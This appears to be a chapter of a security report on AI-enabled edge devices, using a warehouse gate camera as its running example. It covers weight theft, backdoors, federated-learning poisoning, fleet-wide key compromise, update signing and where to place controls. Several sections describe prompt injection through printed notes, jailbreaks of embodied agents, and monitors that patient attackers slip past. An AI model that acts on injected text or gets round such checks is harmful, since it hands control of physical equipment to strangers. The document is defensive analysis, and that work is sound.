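Graphics chips have had the same kind of problem. Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-0478* (2025) describes a flaw that let an unprivileged program use a graphics driver to read and write arbitrary physical memory, including pages used by the kernel.

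Attackers can also target the operations and data inside the accelerator. CertiK's *AI Security Must Go Beyond the Model* reports two flaws in the connection between Android and Google's EdgeTPU. An attacker could use them to run unauthorised operations on the chip or read data stored there. Google rated one flaw High and the other Critical, and included both in its June 2026 security bulletin. CertiK, which found the flaws, sells security services, but Google's ratings support its view that they were serious.

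### When does theft of the weights deserve a high rank?

The points method in ISO/SAE 21434 gives a rough comparison of these attacks on the loading-bay camera. The scores are illustrative and assume that someone has already published the attack method and that the camera has the weakness it exploits.

| Attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
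| Copy unencrypted weights through the service port | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | High |
| Recover weights from a scheme that reuses noise | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 | High |
| Recover a small classifier from its emissions | 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 18 | Medium |
| Recover a two-billion-parameter model from its emissions | 19 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 33 | Very low |
| Plant a backdoor by flipping one bit | 4 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 21 | Low |
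| Take over the runtime with a malformed model file | 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 11 | High |
| Reach the kernel through the accelerator | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 14 | Medium |

The service-port attack is no harder than electromagnetic measurement on any of the five factors, so by Breier and Hou's rule the vendor should close the port before paying for shielding. It should also encrypt the storage and limit what an intruder can read from memory before adding shielding.

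Even then, the model has to be worth more than the attack costs. Suppose recovering a small classifier takes £40,000 in equipment, computing and expert time. A competitor who could train an equivalent for £20,000 would not save money by stealing it this way. But if the training data took years to collect and would cost £2 million to replace, theft would be much cheaper, and the thief would have to do it only once because all 10,000 cameras use the same weights.

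Model theft deserves a high rank when the weights embody data that competitors can't get, when they may reveal private information from the training footage, or when the vendor's business depends on keeping the model exclusive. It can also deserve a high rank when a copy would help an attacker fool the whole fleet. This reason is stronger for a small classifier than for the camera's vision-language model, because an attacker can use a written note against the latter without knowing its weights. Burbano and colleagues also found that patches designed with full access to a similar model's weights worked poorly.

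Model theft should rank low if the vendor made only light changes to a public model, since anyone can download most of what a thief would get. This is probably the case at the loading bay. An attacker who controls the runtime and the accelerator can move the gate, so these deserve the warehouse's attention before the secrecy of the weights does.

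## How does one compromised device reach the network and the fleet?

An attacker who takes over the loading-bay camera controls one gate. To reach the warehouse's other machines or the other 9,999 cameras, they need something that works beyond that camera, such as a credential that other systems accept, a network connection that other machines trust, or a way into the update channel.

### What one stolen key opens

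Suppose a thief extracts the key that a stolen camera uses to authenticate to its cloud service. If every camera has its own key, and the service lets each key act only for its own camera, the thief can impersonate that camera until the operator revokes the key. If all the cameras share a key, the thief can impersonate any of them, and revoking the key would cut off the whole fleet.

Robots from the Chinese company Unitree had a shared key of this kind, which encrypted the Bluetooth exchange owners used to set up the robot's Wi-Fi. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that the Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and the G1 and H1 humanoids used keys written into their software, and that the researcher Andreas Makris had published those keys that July. The only other proof of identity the robot required was a fixed word. It then passed the network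 name and password to a script without checking them, so an attacker could include a command that would run with full administrator rights.

An infected robot could use its own Bluetooth radio to take over other robots nearby without human help. Makris and his colleague Kevin Finisterre warned that this could create a botnet of robots, but their published demonstration only made a robot restart.

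The researchers contacted Unitree in May 2025. According to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory from the security research group AHA!, the company said in July that a fix might take years. It then stopped replying, and the researchers published the flaw on 20 September. Nine days later Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. On 7 October, AHA! confirmed that recent updates hadn't fixed the flaw.

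AHA! estimated a CVSS score of 7.3 out of 10, which indicates little about the danger to a fleet. It scored the attack as requiring some privileges, which it calls somewhat misleading because the login is so easy to bypass. It also scored the attack as having no effect on availability, even though the demonstration restarted the robot.

Giving each device its own key solves this problem only if the vendor's servers handle the keys properly. In a comparable case from 2026, a nearby device could request a Unitree G1's key in encrypted form, which only Unitree's cloud could decrypt. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) explains that the cloud did so for any logged-in account without checking who owned the robot. The researcher Olivier Laflamme combined this with flaws in the robot's Wi-Fi setup and Bluetooth software to gain full control. An attacker with that control could replace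 the onboard models or disable collision detection on a machine weighing about 40 kg. Laflamme tested the attack's spread between only two robots, in one room, so nobody knows how far it would spread in a building with dozens.

Unitree responded much better this time, adding the ownership check within about two months and paying Laflamme $5,000. The check protected other people's robots without changing the robots, but the flaws on the robot are harder to fix. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected. In late August, The Hacker News could not confirm that a fixed version existed, and its *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) notes that owners could still obtain the keys to their own robots. Someone who stole the login for an account with 50 robots could presumably obtain all 50 keys.

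In the abstract for a Chaos Computer Club talk, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao report that another flaw, in Unitree's cloud management service, let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. They also gained full control of a robot's computer through prompt injection. Prompt injection shouldn't give an attacker that much control of the loading-bay camera, as long as neither of its two tools can run commands.

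The same kind of server mistake affected robot vacuum cleaners on a larger scale. Lichtenberg (2026) describes how the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal extracted the token that proved he owned his DJI Romo, and found that DJI's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could view live video from strangers' homes. DroneXL (2026) attributes this to a message server that checked whether a client had logged in but not which devices' messages that client was allowed to read.

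The illustrative ranking gave the camera's credential the same score for one camera as for the fleet, on the assumption that each camera has its own credential. The DJI case shows that the equal scores are justified only if the cloud service also checks what each credential is allowed to do.

### A foothold inside the building

A device can be useful to an attacker simply because of where it sits on a network. In December 2025, an attacker entered the control network of a Polish heat and power plant through a small industrial controller with a built-in mobile modem. The plant supplies heat to about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, from one of Poland's national incident response teams, reconstructs the route:

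1. The attacker entered a wind farm's network through an internet-facing firewall that didn't require a second login factor.
2. They logged in to the wind farm's mobile router, which connected to a private mobile network run by the electricity distributor.
3. They searched the private network and found the plant's controller, whose administrator account still had its default password.
4. They used the controller as a tunnel into the plant's control network and explored it for a week.
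5. On 29 December, they stopped the controllers that ran a steam turbine and a water treatment system.

The plant's operators reacted quickly, so customers kept their heat and electricity. Staff first assumed that one of the contractors doing maintenance at the time had made a mistake. The attacker had damaged the controller so badly that investigators recovered no logs from it.

The attack depended on a private network that let any connected device contact any other. CERT Polska found this configuration was common in Poland and believes it is widespread elsewhere. The attack did not depend on AI, but the loading-bay cameras could be exposed in the same way. If their operator connected all 10,000 through one such network, an attacker who controlled one camera could try to contact every other camera directly.

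The same attacker damaged equipment at about 30 wind and solar farms. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* says companies in this industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen password can give an attacker access to several of them.

Microsoft's *Corporate IoT* (2019) describes how a hacking group it calls STRONTIUM entered corporate networks through an internet phone, an office printer and a video decoder. Two of the devices had default passwords and the other lacked a security update. From these devices, the group listened to network traffic and looked for accounts with more privileges. Microsoft caught the intrusions early and couldn't establish what the group ultimately wanted.

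A camera can also help an intruder who is already inside the network. The runtime-flaw route suggested that an attacker with an office PC gains little from the camera unless it can reach machines that the PC can't. Another reason to use the camera is that its activity may not be monitored. S-RM's *Camera off* (2025) describes an attack in which the ransomware group Akira entered a company's network through a remote-access service. Security software on a server blocked the group's ransomware, so the group ran it from an unsecured webcam that had no such software and encrypted files across the network. S-RM doubts that the webcam had enough storage for security software. The loading-bay camera probably has enough, but the software only helps if someone installs it and reads its alerts.

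### A boot flaw that no update can fix

Secure boot begins with the BootROM, a small program that the manufacturer builds into the chip. The BootROM checks the signature on the next program, which checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. Nobody can alter the BootROM after the chip leaves the factory, which protects it from attackers but also prevents the manufacturer from correcting a mistake in it.

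Kaspersky ICS CERT's *KLCERT-25-012* (2026) describes such a mistake in seven series of Qualcomm chips. The mistake lets someone with physical access bypass secure boot and run their own code with the highest privileges. It is in a recovery mode meant for repairs, which runs before the operating system starts. Kaspersky (2026) says that the chips are used in phones, car components and connected devices, and that other Qualcomm chips may also be affected.

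The advisory rates the attack's complexity as high, but Kaspersky also says that a few minutes with the device are enough. Both can be true if most of the difficulty is in developing the attack. The two statements support Breier and Hou's advice to rate an attack for someone who repeats it.

According to OffSeq's *Breaking down the new Qualcomm chip vulnerability*, a summary of Kaspersky's blog post, Qualcomm plans to fix the flaw in future chips, and there are no known attacks using it. The summary also says the malicious code doesn't appear to survive a complete loss of power. An ordinary restart is less reliable because, Kaspersky warns, a compromised device can appear to restart without doing so. Unplugging a mains-powered camera with no backup battery could clear the code, but this wouldn't help if the attacker had already copied the camera's keys.

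If the loading-bay cameras used one of these chips, all 10,000 would have the flaw for as long as they stayed in service. An attacker would still need physical access to each camera, which is slow once they are installed around the country. Tampering with them before delivery would be much quicker, and Kaspersky specifically warns about the supply chain. If the cameras shared a key, the attacker would need physical access to only one.

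### Why a genuine update can be dangerous

An attacker can use the update channel to send software to every camera, so the cameras must be able to recognise genuine updates. The camera's signature check verifies firmware, but only if it is switched on. At most of the Polish wind and solar farms, the attacker used a default account to load corrupted firmware onto controllers, which then restarted endlessly. Some of the controllers could have checked signatures, but CERT Polska found that none had the feature enabled. A known vulnerability would have let the attacker bypass the check anyway.

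Even a working signature check will accept an old file, because its signature is still valid. In a rollback attack, the attacker offers the camera an earlier, genuine version with a flaw that the vendor has since fixed. In a freeze attack, they keep sending the camera the same outdated information, so it never detects a newer version. The Update Framework (TUF), an open design for secure software updates, also describes a fast-forward attack, in which the attacker inflates the version numbers the camera has recorded so that every real update looks old.

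### How TUF and Uptane divide the keys

The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* describes four signing roles, each with its own keys and a minimum number of signatures. The *root* role lists the keys that belong to the other roles. The *targets* role approves the files. The *snapshot* role records which versions of the approval lists belong together, and the *timestamp* role confirms which snapshot is latest.

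Suppose the camera's vendor adopted TUF and required two of three targets keys for every release. The camera would check for an update as follows:

1. It starts with the root file it already trusts, and accepts a new one only if enough of the old and new root keys have signed it.
2. It downloads the timestamp file and rejects it if it has expired or is older than the last one.
3. It downloads the snapshot named in the timestamp file and checks its signature.
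4. It downloads the targets file listed in the snapshot and checks that two of the three targets keys have signed it.
5. It downloads the firmware and compares its size and cryptographic hash with the values in the targets file.

The timestamp and snapshot keys usually have to be online because the server signs new files often. The vendor can keep the root and targets keys offline, where they are much harder to steal.

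| Keys the attacker has | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | Hide new updates from the cameras |
| Timestamp and snapshot | Also combine approval lists that the vendor never released together |
| One of the three targets keys | Nothing without a second one |
| Two targets keys, timestamp and snapshot | Install malicious firmware |
| Enough root keys | Replace all the other keys |

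Suppose each targets key has a 2% chance of being stolen in a year. The chance of losing at least two out of three in that year is about 0.12%, roughly one-seventeenth of the risk with a single key. This assumes that the thefts are independent. If the vendor keeps all three keys in the same safe, most of the benefit disappears.

Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls frequent timestamps by far the most controversial part of the design, because they address a fairly narrow threat. That threat matters for a camera that stays on a wall for a decade. But the camera sometimes loses its connection, so an expired timestamp should stop it from installing anything new, but not from opening the gate.

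Uptane adapts TUF to vehicles, which contain many small computers that need different software. It uses two repositories. The image repository lists every genuine file and can rely on offline keys. The director repository lists the files each vehicle should install, so its keys must be online. A computer that runs the full checks installs a file only if both repositories list it. An attacker who steals only the director's keys can therefore choose among genuine files but can't add a malicious one. Some of a vehicle's weaker computers check only the director's list and rely on a more powerful computer for the rest, so they lose this protection if an attacker controls both that computer and the director's keys.

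The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, is working on a format called the SUIT manifest, which was still a draft in June 2026. Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format*, define a manifest as a bundle of information about a piece of code or data, including where to find it, which devices it is for and how to protect it cryptographically. The manifest gives a device the details it needs to install an update, whereas TUF determines whose approval the update needs. With a manifest, the loading-bay camera could refuse genuine firmware meant for a different camera. The manifest also carries a sequence number, so a device can reject older manifests.

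### Why model updates need separate treatment

Delivering models separately from firmware is practical for vendors, who may retrain a model every week but release firmware only a few times a year. The risk is that the firmware team protects its update channel carefully while another team's automated system publishes weights that are unsigned or signed with a key stored on a server.

TUF lets the targets role delegate part of its authority. The vendor could give keys to the model team that approve model files but not firmware. Someone who stole those keys could make the camera misread labels but couldn't sign firmware that drives the gate motor directly. This assumes the camera checks the signature before the runtime parses the file, since a malformed model can otherwise take over the runtime.

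A genuine model can also fail if the device's other software is incompatible with it. For example, if the vendor retrains the model on larger images but a camera still has the old preprocessing code, the camera may misread labels even though both files have valid signatures. The vendor can prevent this by approving compatible versions together. The camera should reject old models as well as old firmware, because an earlier model may follow instructions in printed notes that the current one ignores.

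A valid signature doesn't show that a model behaves well, and ordinary testing can miss a backdoor. Suppose the vendor tests a model that secretly accepts any label with a small blue star. If the model makes no errors on 10,000 ordinary labels, that is good evidence that it misreads fewer than about 0.03% of similar labels, but no evidence of how it handles labels with blue stars.

### Poisoning through updates that cameras send back

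In fleets that use federated learning, each device trains its copy of the model on local data and sends the resulting changes to a server, which combines them into a new model for every device. The data stays on the device, but a compromised device can send harmful changes. Sen and Dasgupta note that these can reduce the model's accuracy or plant a backdoor, and that the server can't easily distinguish them from legitimate changes from devices with unusual data.

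If the cameras used federated learning and the server averaged their changes, one camera could determine the result. Suppose an attacker wants to increase a weight by 0.01 and the other 9,999 cameras propose no change. If the attacker's camera sends an increase of 100, the average is 0.01. If the server limits each camera's change to 0.05, the attacker needs 2,000 cameras to have the same effect. A shared credential could let one attacker pose as all 2,000.

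Some systems use secure aggregation, which hides each device's changes and reveals only the combined result. As Sen and Dasgupta point out, this protects privacy but makes it harder for the server to find a device that sends harmful changes.

### How many cameras does each key reach?

In the attack tree for the gate, an attacker needs 30 working days to obtain a camera's credential and 185 days to get malicious firmware signed and delivered. The table uses these invented figures to compare the keys.

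| What the attacker obtains | Working days | Cameras reached | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One camera's own key, with proper server checks | 30 | 1 | Impersonation of that camera |
| One camera's own key, without ownership checks | 30 | Up to 10,000 | Whatever the server allows |
| A key shared by all cameras | 30 | Up to 10,000 | Impersonation of any camera |
| Control of the signing key and update delivery | 185 | Up to 10,000 | Control of firmware and gates |

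With separate keys and proper checks, the attacker would have to repeat the theft for each camera. Even if every camera after the first took only two days, the whole fleet would take 20,028 working days, or about 80 years for one person. A shared key reduces the work to about a minute and a half per camera. With the signing key, the work is about nine minutes per camera, but the attacker gains far more control.

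An attacker with the signing key can compromise the whole fleet only if they can also deliver the firmware. Without access to the update servers, they could install it only on cameras they can reach another way, such as through a service port or a warehouse network. Offline cameras would also be unaffected until they reconnected.

Recovery would be hardest after misuse of the signing key. The vendor would normally send firmware that trusts a new key, but malicious firmware can block the update. Makris warned that an attacker could block new firmware on a Unitree robot in this way without the owner noticing. If updates were blocked on all the cameras and a technician could restore ten a day by hand, the job would take 1,000 working days.

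## Where must controls apply?

To keep strangers from opening the gate, the controls have to break every minimal cut set in its attack tree. Each route therefore needs a control, but the camera's designers still have to decide where on the route to put it. The position matters because some controls stop working once an attacker gets past the step before them.

### The placement rule

The control is better placed in separate software between the model and the gate, because that software can refuse a request however the model came to make it. Designers could instead add a line to the model's instructions telling it to ignore printed orders. However, the model may still follow a sheet that a visitor holds up, in which case the same attack has also defeated that instruction.

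An attacker who reaches a control has already completed the earlier steps of the attack, so designers should judge the control by how it performs then. Every route to a high-ranked asset therefore needs at least one control that still works when everything before it on the route has failed.

The same reasoning shows when a second control adds nothing. The chance that an attack gets past two controls is:

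P(passes the first) × P(passes the second, given that it passed the first)

Suppose two controls each stop 90% of attacks when tested alone. If they fail for unrelated reasons, 1% of attacks (10% × 10%) get past both. If every image that fools one also fools the other, 10% get through.

### Four controls for five routes

Four controls are enough to put at least one on each of the camera's five routes:

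- **An action check outside the model.** A small separate program is the only software with access to the gate driver, and it decides whether each request meets fixed rules.
- **Signature checks on firmware and models.** The camera verifies every file from both update channels before any other software reads it.
- **A device-bound key.** A security chip creates the camera's private key and never releases it, so a thief can't copy the credential to another machine.
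- **Process confinement.** The operating system lets the model runtime use only the files, devices and network addresses on a short list, and refuses everything else. This is called default deny.

| Control | Printed text | Stolen credential | Altered model file | Malicious firmware | Runtime flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action check | Yes | | Yes | | |
| Signature checks | | | Yes | Yes | |
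| Device-bound key | | Yes | | | |
| Process confinement | | | | | Yes |

Removing any one of the four controls leaves an attack route open. Without the action check, for example, no control would stop an attack that uses a printed sheet from reaching the motor. Only the route through an altered model file has two controls. If a supplier insider gets a backdoored model signed, the action check can still block the model's request.

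The action check doesn't protect against the stolen credential, because the attacker has added a false delivery to the list the check relies on. Malicious firmware can replace the check or drive the motor directly. It also defeats confinement, because the firmware includes the operating system that enforces it. Signature checks don't protect against the runtime flaw, because the malformed data arrives in unsigned network traffic.

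### How each control fails

The camera's decision code already provides a weak action check by confirming that the pallet number is on the day's list. But the number comes from the camera's image or from a lookup made by the model, so a sheet or label that misleads the model can also satisfy the check. Liu and colleagues warn of the same problem when a planner and a supposedly independent judge share corrupted information about the world.

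The action check needs evidence from another source. The warehouse could send each haulier a one-time code, which the driver types on a keypad wired to the check. Someone with a printed order or a forged label wouldn't have the code. Robots can sometimes get independent evidence from their own joint sensors. *SoK*, a 2025 review of humanoid robot security, describes an assistive robot that combined two kinds of position sensor and detected faults by comparing expected and measured values.

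Even when it has good evidence, a check that judges one action at a time can miss a harmful sequence. *SoK*, a 2026 review of robots run by foundation models, cites an attack called Blindfold that splits a malicious goal into actions that each look harmless. At the loading bay, a series of permitted openings could keep the gate open all afternoon. The action check should also limit how often the gate opens and accept each delivery only once.

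Signature checks don't stop an attacker who has the signing key, as the malicious-firmware route assumes. The "Yes" in the table means that the check forces the attacker to spend an estimated 180 days getting the firmware signed. Once the firmware is signed, the check no longer satisfies the placement rule. Requiring several keys, as The Update Framework allows, makes it harder to get malicious firmware signed. But stopping that firmware from closing the gate on someone requires a control it can't override, such as a pressure strip that cuts power to the motor directly. To prevent theft from the warehouse, the warehouse could also use its own equipment to cut the motor's power outside delivery hours.

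An intruder who controls the camera can still misuse a device-bound key by asking the chip to sign whatever they like, and so can a thief who steals the camera with the chip inside. The cloud service should therefore let the camera's account read the delivery list but never edit it, and the operator should revoke the key of any missing camera.

Confining a program to a list of allowed addresses fails if one of those addresses is useful to the attacker. Wang and Zheng (2026) note that a program allowed to reach a legitimate service may also reach an attacker's endpoint at the same internet address. Their tool Sandlock, which confines code run by AI agents, can therefore also restrict web requests by method, host and path. For encrypted traffic, this works only if the confined program trusts a certificate that lets Sandlock read the traffic.

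Wang and Zheng also assume the kernel is trustworthy. That assumption fails on a camera whose accelerator can overwrite the kernel's memory. Confining the runtime on such a camera protects very little until someone fixes the accelerator's memory access.

### Enforcement points from sensor to actuator

An enforcement point is a place in the hardware, software or network where a control can block an operation. The camera has at least seven.

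| Enforcement point | What it can refuse | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Image preprocessing | Text outside the area where labels appear | An order printed on the label |
| Model loader | Unsigned or outdated files | A stolen signing key |
| Accelerator's memory access | Reads and writes outside a program's own memory | A driver that doesn't check addresses |
| Operating system and network | Files, programs and hosts not on the list | A flaw in the kernel |
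| Action check | Requests with no delivery, time slot or driver's code | A false entry on the delivery list |
| Protected part of the processor | Motor commands outside expected limits | False readings from the motor's sensors |
| Gate hardware | Movement while something is in the way | Someone who rewires the gate |

Controls near the sensor can stop an attack early, but they have the least information about what the device will do. The actual command can be checked by controls near the motor, although they may not have access to the reason it was sent.

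Memory isolation is harder on devices like this camera than on servers. *SoK*, the review of 51 designs for protecting accelerators, notes that some accelerators have their own memory while others share main memory with the processor and other components. Eleven of the designs for Arm processors, which are common in small devices, were for accelerators with shared memory. A maker whose accelerator shares memory should ask which component separates the model's memory from the rest.

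A trusted execution environment can protect the last software check before the motor. *CyFence* (2025) uses control theory to calculate the range of outputs a healthy controller should produce, then compares the real outputs with that range inside Arm TrustZone, a protected environment built into many Arm chips. It tested this on a car's anti-lock brakes and reports negligible delay. The approach suits a gate motor, whose normal behaviour is easy to calculate, but would be much harder to apply to a robot arm whose learned policy may have many acceptable ways to pick up a cup.

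A protected check is useless if the main operating system can prevent it from running on time. *Ringmaster* (2026) lets protected programs use the operating system's input and output functions without waiting for them, so safety-critical code can keep running if a compromised operating system stops responding.

The final limits should be as close to the motor as possible. *PhyAgentOS* (2026), a software design for robots, has five layers of checks. The first rejects invalid combinations of components before a task starts. The last sets limits near the actuator that stay active when the software or communications above them fail. A pressure strip on the gate likewise works even if every program on the camera is malicious.

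### Releasing weights and keys only to a trusted device

The four controls mostly limit what an attacker can do with the camera. They don't stop a thief or intruder from taking the weights while the camera holds them decrypted. In its September 2026 edge guidance, Microsoft proposes that a device receive weights, keys and sensitive data only after providing evidence that it is trustworthy.

Attestation is cryptographic evidence of which software the device is running, and provenance is evidence of where each component came from and how it was built. Microsoft requires both because approved software can load a poisoned model, and a genuine model can run on a compromised device. The computer that built the model must also provide evidence, as must each earlier system in the chain, back to hardware that the verifier accepts.

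At the loading bay, the process might work like this:

1. The camera starts, and its security chip signs a record of the software that is running.
2. A server compares the record with the approved versions.
3. The server checks the provenance of the model, the operator's instructions and the tool descriptions.
4. If everything matches, the server releases the key that decrypts the weights and a credential for the cloud service.
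5. The release expires after a fixed time unless the camera provides fresh evidence.

Microsoft calls the release a renewable lease because a device that is trustworthy one day may not be the next. The proposal would make stolen storage chips useless and limit how long an intruder could use a credential. It would not stop the camera's model from following instructions on a printed sheet, because the camera would still be running the approved software. Microsoft acknowledges this and recommends a separate check on the model's actions.

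The quality of attestation evidence depends on the hardware. Microsoft warns that accelerator drivers and direct memory access add to the components the device has to trust. *SoK* found that most accelerator designs lacked some of the support needed to ensure correct attestation. A flaw in the chip's first boot program, like the one Kaspersky found, could also let an attacker run malicious software while presenting evidence that the device is running the approved version. Microsoft's guidance describes a pattern and reports no tests of it.

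The proposal is weakest when the camera is offline. Microsoft says disconnected devices can't rely on live detection, policy updates or revocation, so they have to verify and enforce locally. It recommends postponing risky operations if the hardware can't provide acceptable evidence, but postponing them is difficult when a lorry is waiting.

The length of the lease is then a security decision. If the lease lasts a day and the connection is down for three, the camera loses access to its model after the first day and staff have to operate the gate by hand. If it lasts a week, a stolen camera may still be able to decrypt the model for up to a week. The camera also needs a clock that a thief can't turn back.

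Giving the cloud credential and the weights separate leases would reduce the problem. The credential is useless without a connection, so it can expire within hours with almost no loss of function. The weights need a longer lease because the camera uses them offline. A server inside the warehouse could renew leases during an internet outage, but the network intruder would then have a good reason to attack that server.

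### Harden the model or assume it is hijacked?

Researchers disagree about how much to rely on the model itself. One approach is to make the model and its inputs safer through training, better instructions and filters. Liu and colleagues note that training adds little delay and can help across many tasks, but that nobody can train for every future attack.

The other approach is to assume that the attack succeeds and limit what the hijacked model can do. Exein argues that prompt injection has no general fix, so enforcement has to be in the kernel, operating system or hardware, where a prompt can't reach it. It prefers lists of permitted actions because a list of forbidden ones misses any action its author forgot. Microsoft's edge guidance takes a similar approach, in which the model recommends an action and fixed software decides whether to allow it. Exein reports no measurements, so evidence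 for enforcement has to come from other sources.

#### Results for hardening and filters

Simple measures can work well. Samarakoon and colleagues found that the warning to ignore written orders only partly protected GPT-4o, but it cut the success rate of their test notes from 29.4% to 0.3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Asking the same model, in a separate call, whether its plan followed the original command reduced the success rate from 27.0% to 4.1% on GPT-4o and from 29.4% to 2.9% on Gemini.

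The second call therefore removed about 85% and 90% of the successful attacks, even though the same model was checking its own work. Its failures only partly overlapped with those of the first call. The remaining failures are a concern because they were concentrated in particular kinds of note, such as, for Gemini, those posing as safety notices, and an attacker would use one of those kinds.

Covering all the text in the image stopped every note, but a camera that has to read labels can't use this filter. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) found that neither image compression nor blurring was enough to suppress its adversarial patches. On a real robot arm without these filters, a printed patch reduced the arm's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another.

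Another option is a trained monitor that watches a task and intervenes when it predicts danger. *RedVLA* (2026) tested one on robot policies in simulated scenes. On tasks like those in its training data, the monitor cut the attack success rate from 90.9% to 31.4%, while success on harmless tasks fell by about 4 percentage points. On unfamiliar tasks, success on harmless tasks fell by 10 points and attack success fell from 98.3% to 46.7%, which is still high enough to be a serious threat.

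*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison. It tested six guardrails, which are separate components that inspect a robot's instructions, plans or actions. It tested each one on five kinds of jailbreak in a household simulator, and on 300 safe tasks. The table shows results for four guardrails with GPT-4o as the planner. Both classifiers checked the written plan without an image.

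| Guardrail | Method | Attacks that caused harm | Safe tasks blocked | Safe tasks completed | Guardrail's own delay per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.7% | | 64.8% | |
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules for each action | 35.6% | 3.4% | 63.8% | About 0 s |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Trained classifier | 21.2% | 21.7% | 53.0% | 0.1–0.6 s |
| EMBGuard | Trained classifier | 19.6% | 31.1% | 45.8% | 0.1–0.6 s |
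| RoboSafe | Language model applies safety rules to each action | 5.8% | 91.0% | 11.3% | 22.8 s |

RoboSafe barely distinguished between attacks and safe tasks, although it looks like the strongest defence. It intervened in about 93% of the attacks and 91% of the safe tasks. Llama Guard did much better when it checked the instruction before planning began, intervening in 60% of attacks and only 2.7% of safe tasks. With this check, 20.1% of attacks caused harm.

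These results, which seem to favour filters over fixed rules, don't transfer well to the loading bay. The attacks came through the user's instruction, whereas a visitor's order arrives in the image. When Wang and colleagues gave Llama Guard the robot's view as well as the instruction, the share of attacks it missed rose from 40% to 54%. Fixed rules were also at a disadvantage in a simulated home, where a robot can cause a fire or break something in too many ways to list. The loading-bay camera has only one action that matters, so its designers can write down nearly everything that makes an opening legitimate.

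Even a low false-alarm rate can be too high for a fleet. Suppose each of the 10,000 bays receives 40 lorries a day, and one delivery in 10,000 is an attack. A filter with Llama Guard's rates would catch 24 of the 40 daily attacks and raise about 10,700 false alarms. About one alarm in 450 would be real, and staff would probably stop taking the alarms seriously.

#### Results for enforcement outside the model

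*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) focuses on actions that are physically safe but unauthorised. In its example, a hospital robot taking medicine to Station 101 sees a notice saying that the station is closed and deliveries should go to Station 103. The new route is free of collisions, so a safety check would allow it.

In one design, an action must pass two separate gates. One checks physical safety, and the other compares the action with a mission signed by the operator, which specifies the robot, objects, places, permitted actions and time limit. Every piece of information also carries a label recording its source. Text from the camera can describe the surroundings, but it can't change the destination.

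In 240 trials with two language models, the models followed the injected instruction 109 times. The authorisation gate rejected all 109 resulting actions, which is encouraging but unsurprising because the gate compares each action with a list that the attacker can't change. The trials used no robot or simulator, and they don't show how often a gate like this would obstruct legitimate work. For example, if Station 101 really were closed, the robot would need a new signed mission before it could deliver the medicine.

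*ConfGuard* (2026) applies this approach to AI agents that plan industrial maintenance. Its monitor accepts only actions that a fixed reference policy already endorses, so injected text never changed the monitored decision. The paper rightly notes that this result follows from the design and isn't a measured rate. The monitor also caught attackers who tried to cause as much damage as possible, but a patient attacker who adjusted the plan in every time window while staying within the permitted limits got through at a rate of 0.638.

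For the loading-bay camera, enforcement outside the model should come first, because only that satisfies the placement rule on the printed-text route. A warning in the model's instructions is still worth adding, since it takes almost no effort and reduces how often the action check is needed. For a robot arm, the quality of the model matters more, because an outside check can limit the arm's speed, force and reach but may be unable to detect whether it is picking up the right bottle.

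### What the controls cost

Some controls are too slow for fast devices. The robot policy π0 makes a decision roughly every 53 milliseconds, but the classifiers that Wang and colleagues tested took between 120 and 600 milliseconds per task. Liu and colleagues suggest running simple geometric checks on every movement and having a larger model review the situation less often, or when something looks unusual. The gate can tolerate an extra second, so it can use slower controls.

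Confinement adds little delay. On a workstation, Wang and Zheng measured about 5 milliseconds of added delay when a confined program started and no noticeable slowdown in a database afterwards. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a heavier form of isolation on hospital servers, reports 2 to 5 milliseconds of added delay for each new network connection and 20–40% slower file reads. If the camera normally takes 20 seconds to load its model, the slower reads might add four to eight seconds at startup.

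Kernel age may be a bigger obstacle than speed. Sandlock does not run on Linux kernels older than 6.12, so it wouldn't work on many devices already in service. It also looks up each permitted host's address only once, when the program starts. This prevents an attacker from redirecting the hostname later, but a camera that runs for months could lose contact with its cloud service if the service's address changed.

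*ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) tested a monitor for long-running tasks in ROS 2, widely used robot software. The monitor tracks each task from request to completion and can intervene if the task breaks a rule. Its overhead grew roughly in line with the number of tasks, and would be negligible for a gate with one simple task.

Power matters mainly for controls that run another model. At about 18 joules per short answer, a second call for each of 1,000 daily decisions would use 5 watt-hours per camera per day. That is trivial for a camera on mains power, though it totals 50 kilowatt-hours a day across the fleet. On a drone, using the same energy would reduce flight time.

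### Should a blocked device stop or continue?

A control that refuses an action must also determine what happens next. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that repeating the last command, though it avoids a sudden change, is especially dangerous if the command sets a speed or a turning force. An arm told to move at 10 centimetres a second will travel another 20 centimetres if its software repeats the command for two seconds. *Physical AI* recommends a separate fast control loop that uses only actions a gate has already checked, so that the robot doesn't depend on the large model for every adjustment.

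Stopping isn't always safe either. A drone that switches off its motors will fall, and a car that halts in a motorway lane may cause a crash. The loading-bay gate needs different responses for its two movements. If the action check blocks a request to open the gate, the gate should stay shut and call a member of staff. If the pressure strip detects someone while the gate is closing, the motor should stop and reverse.

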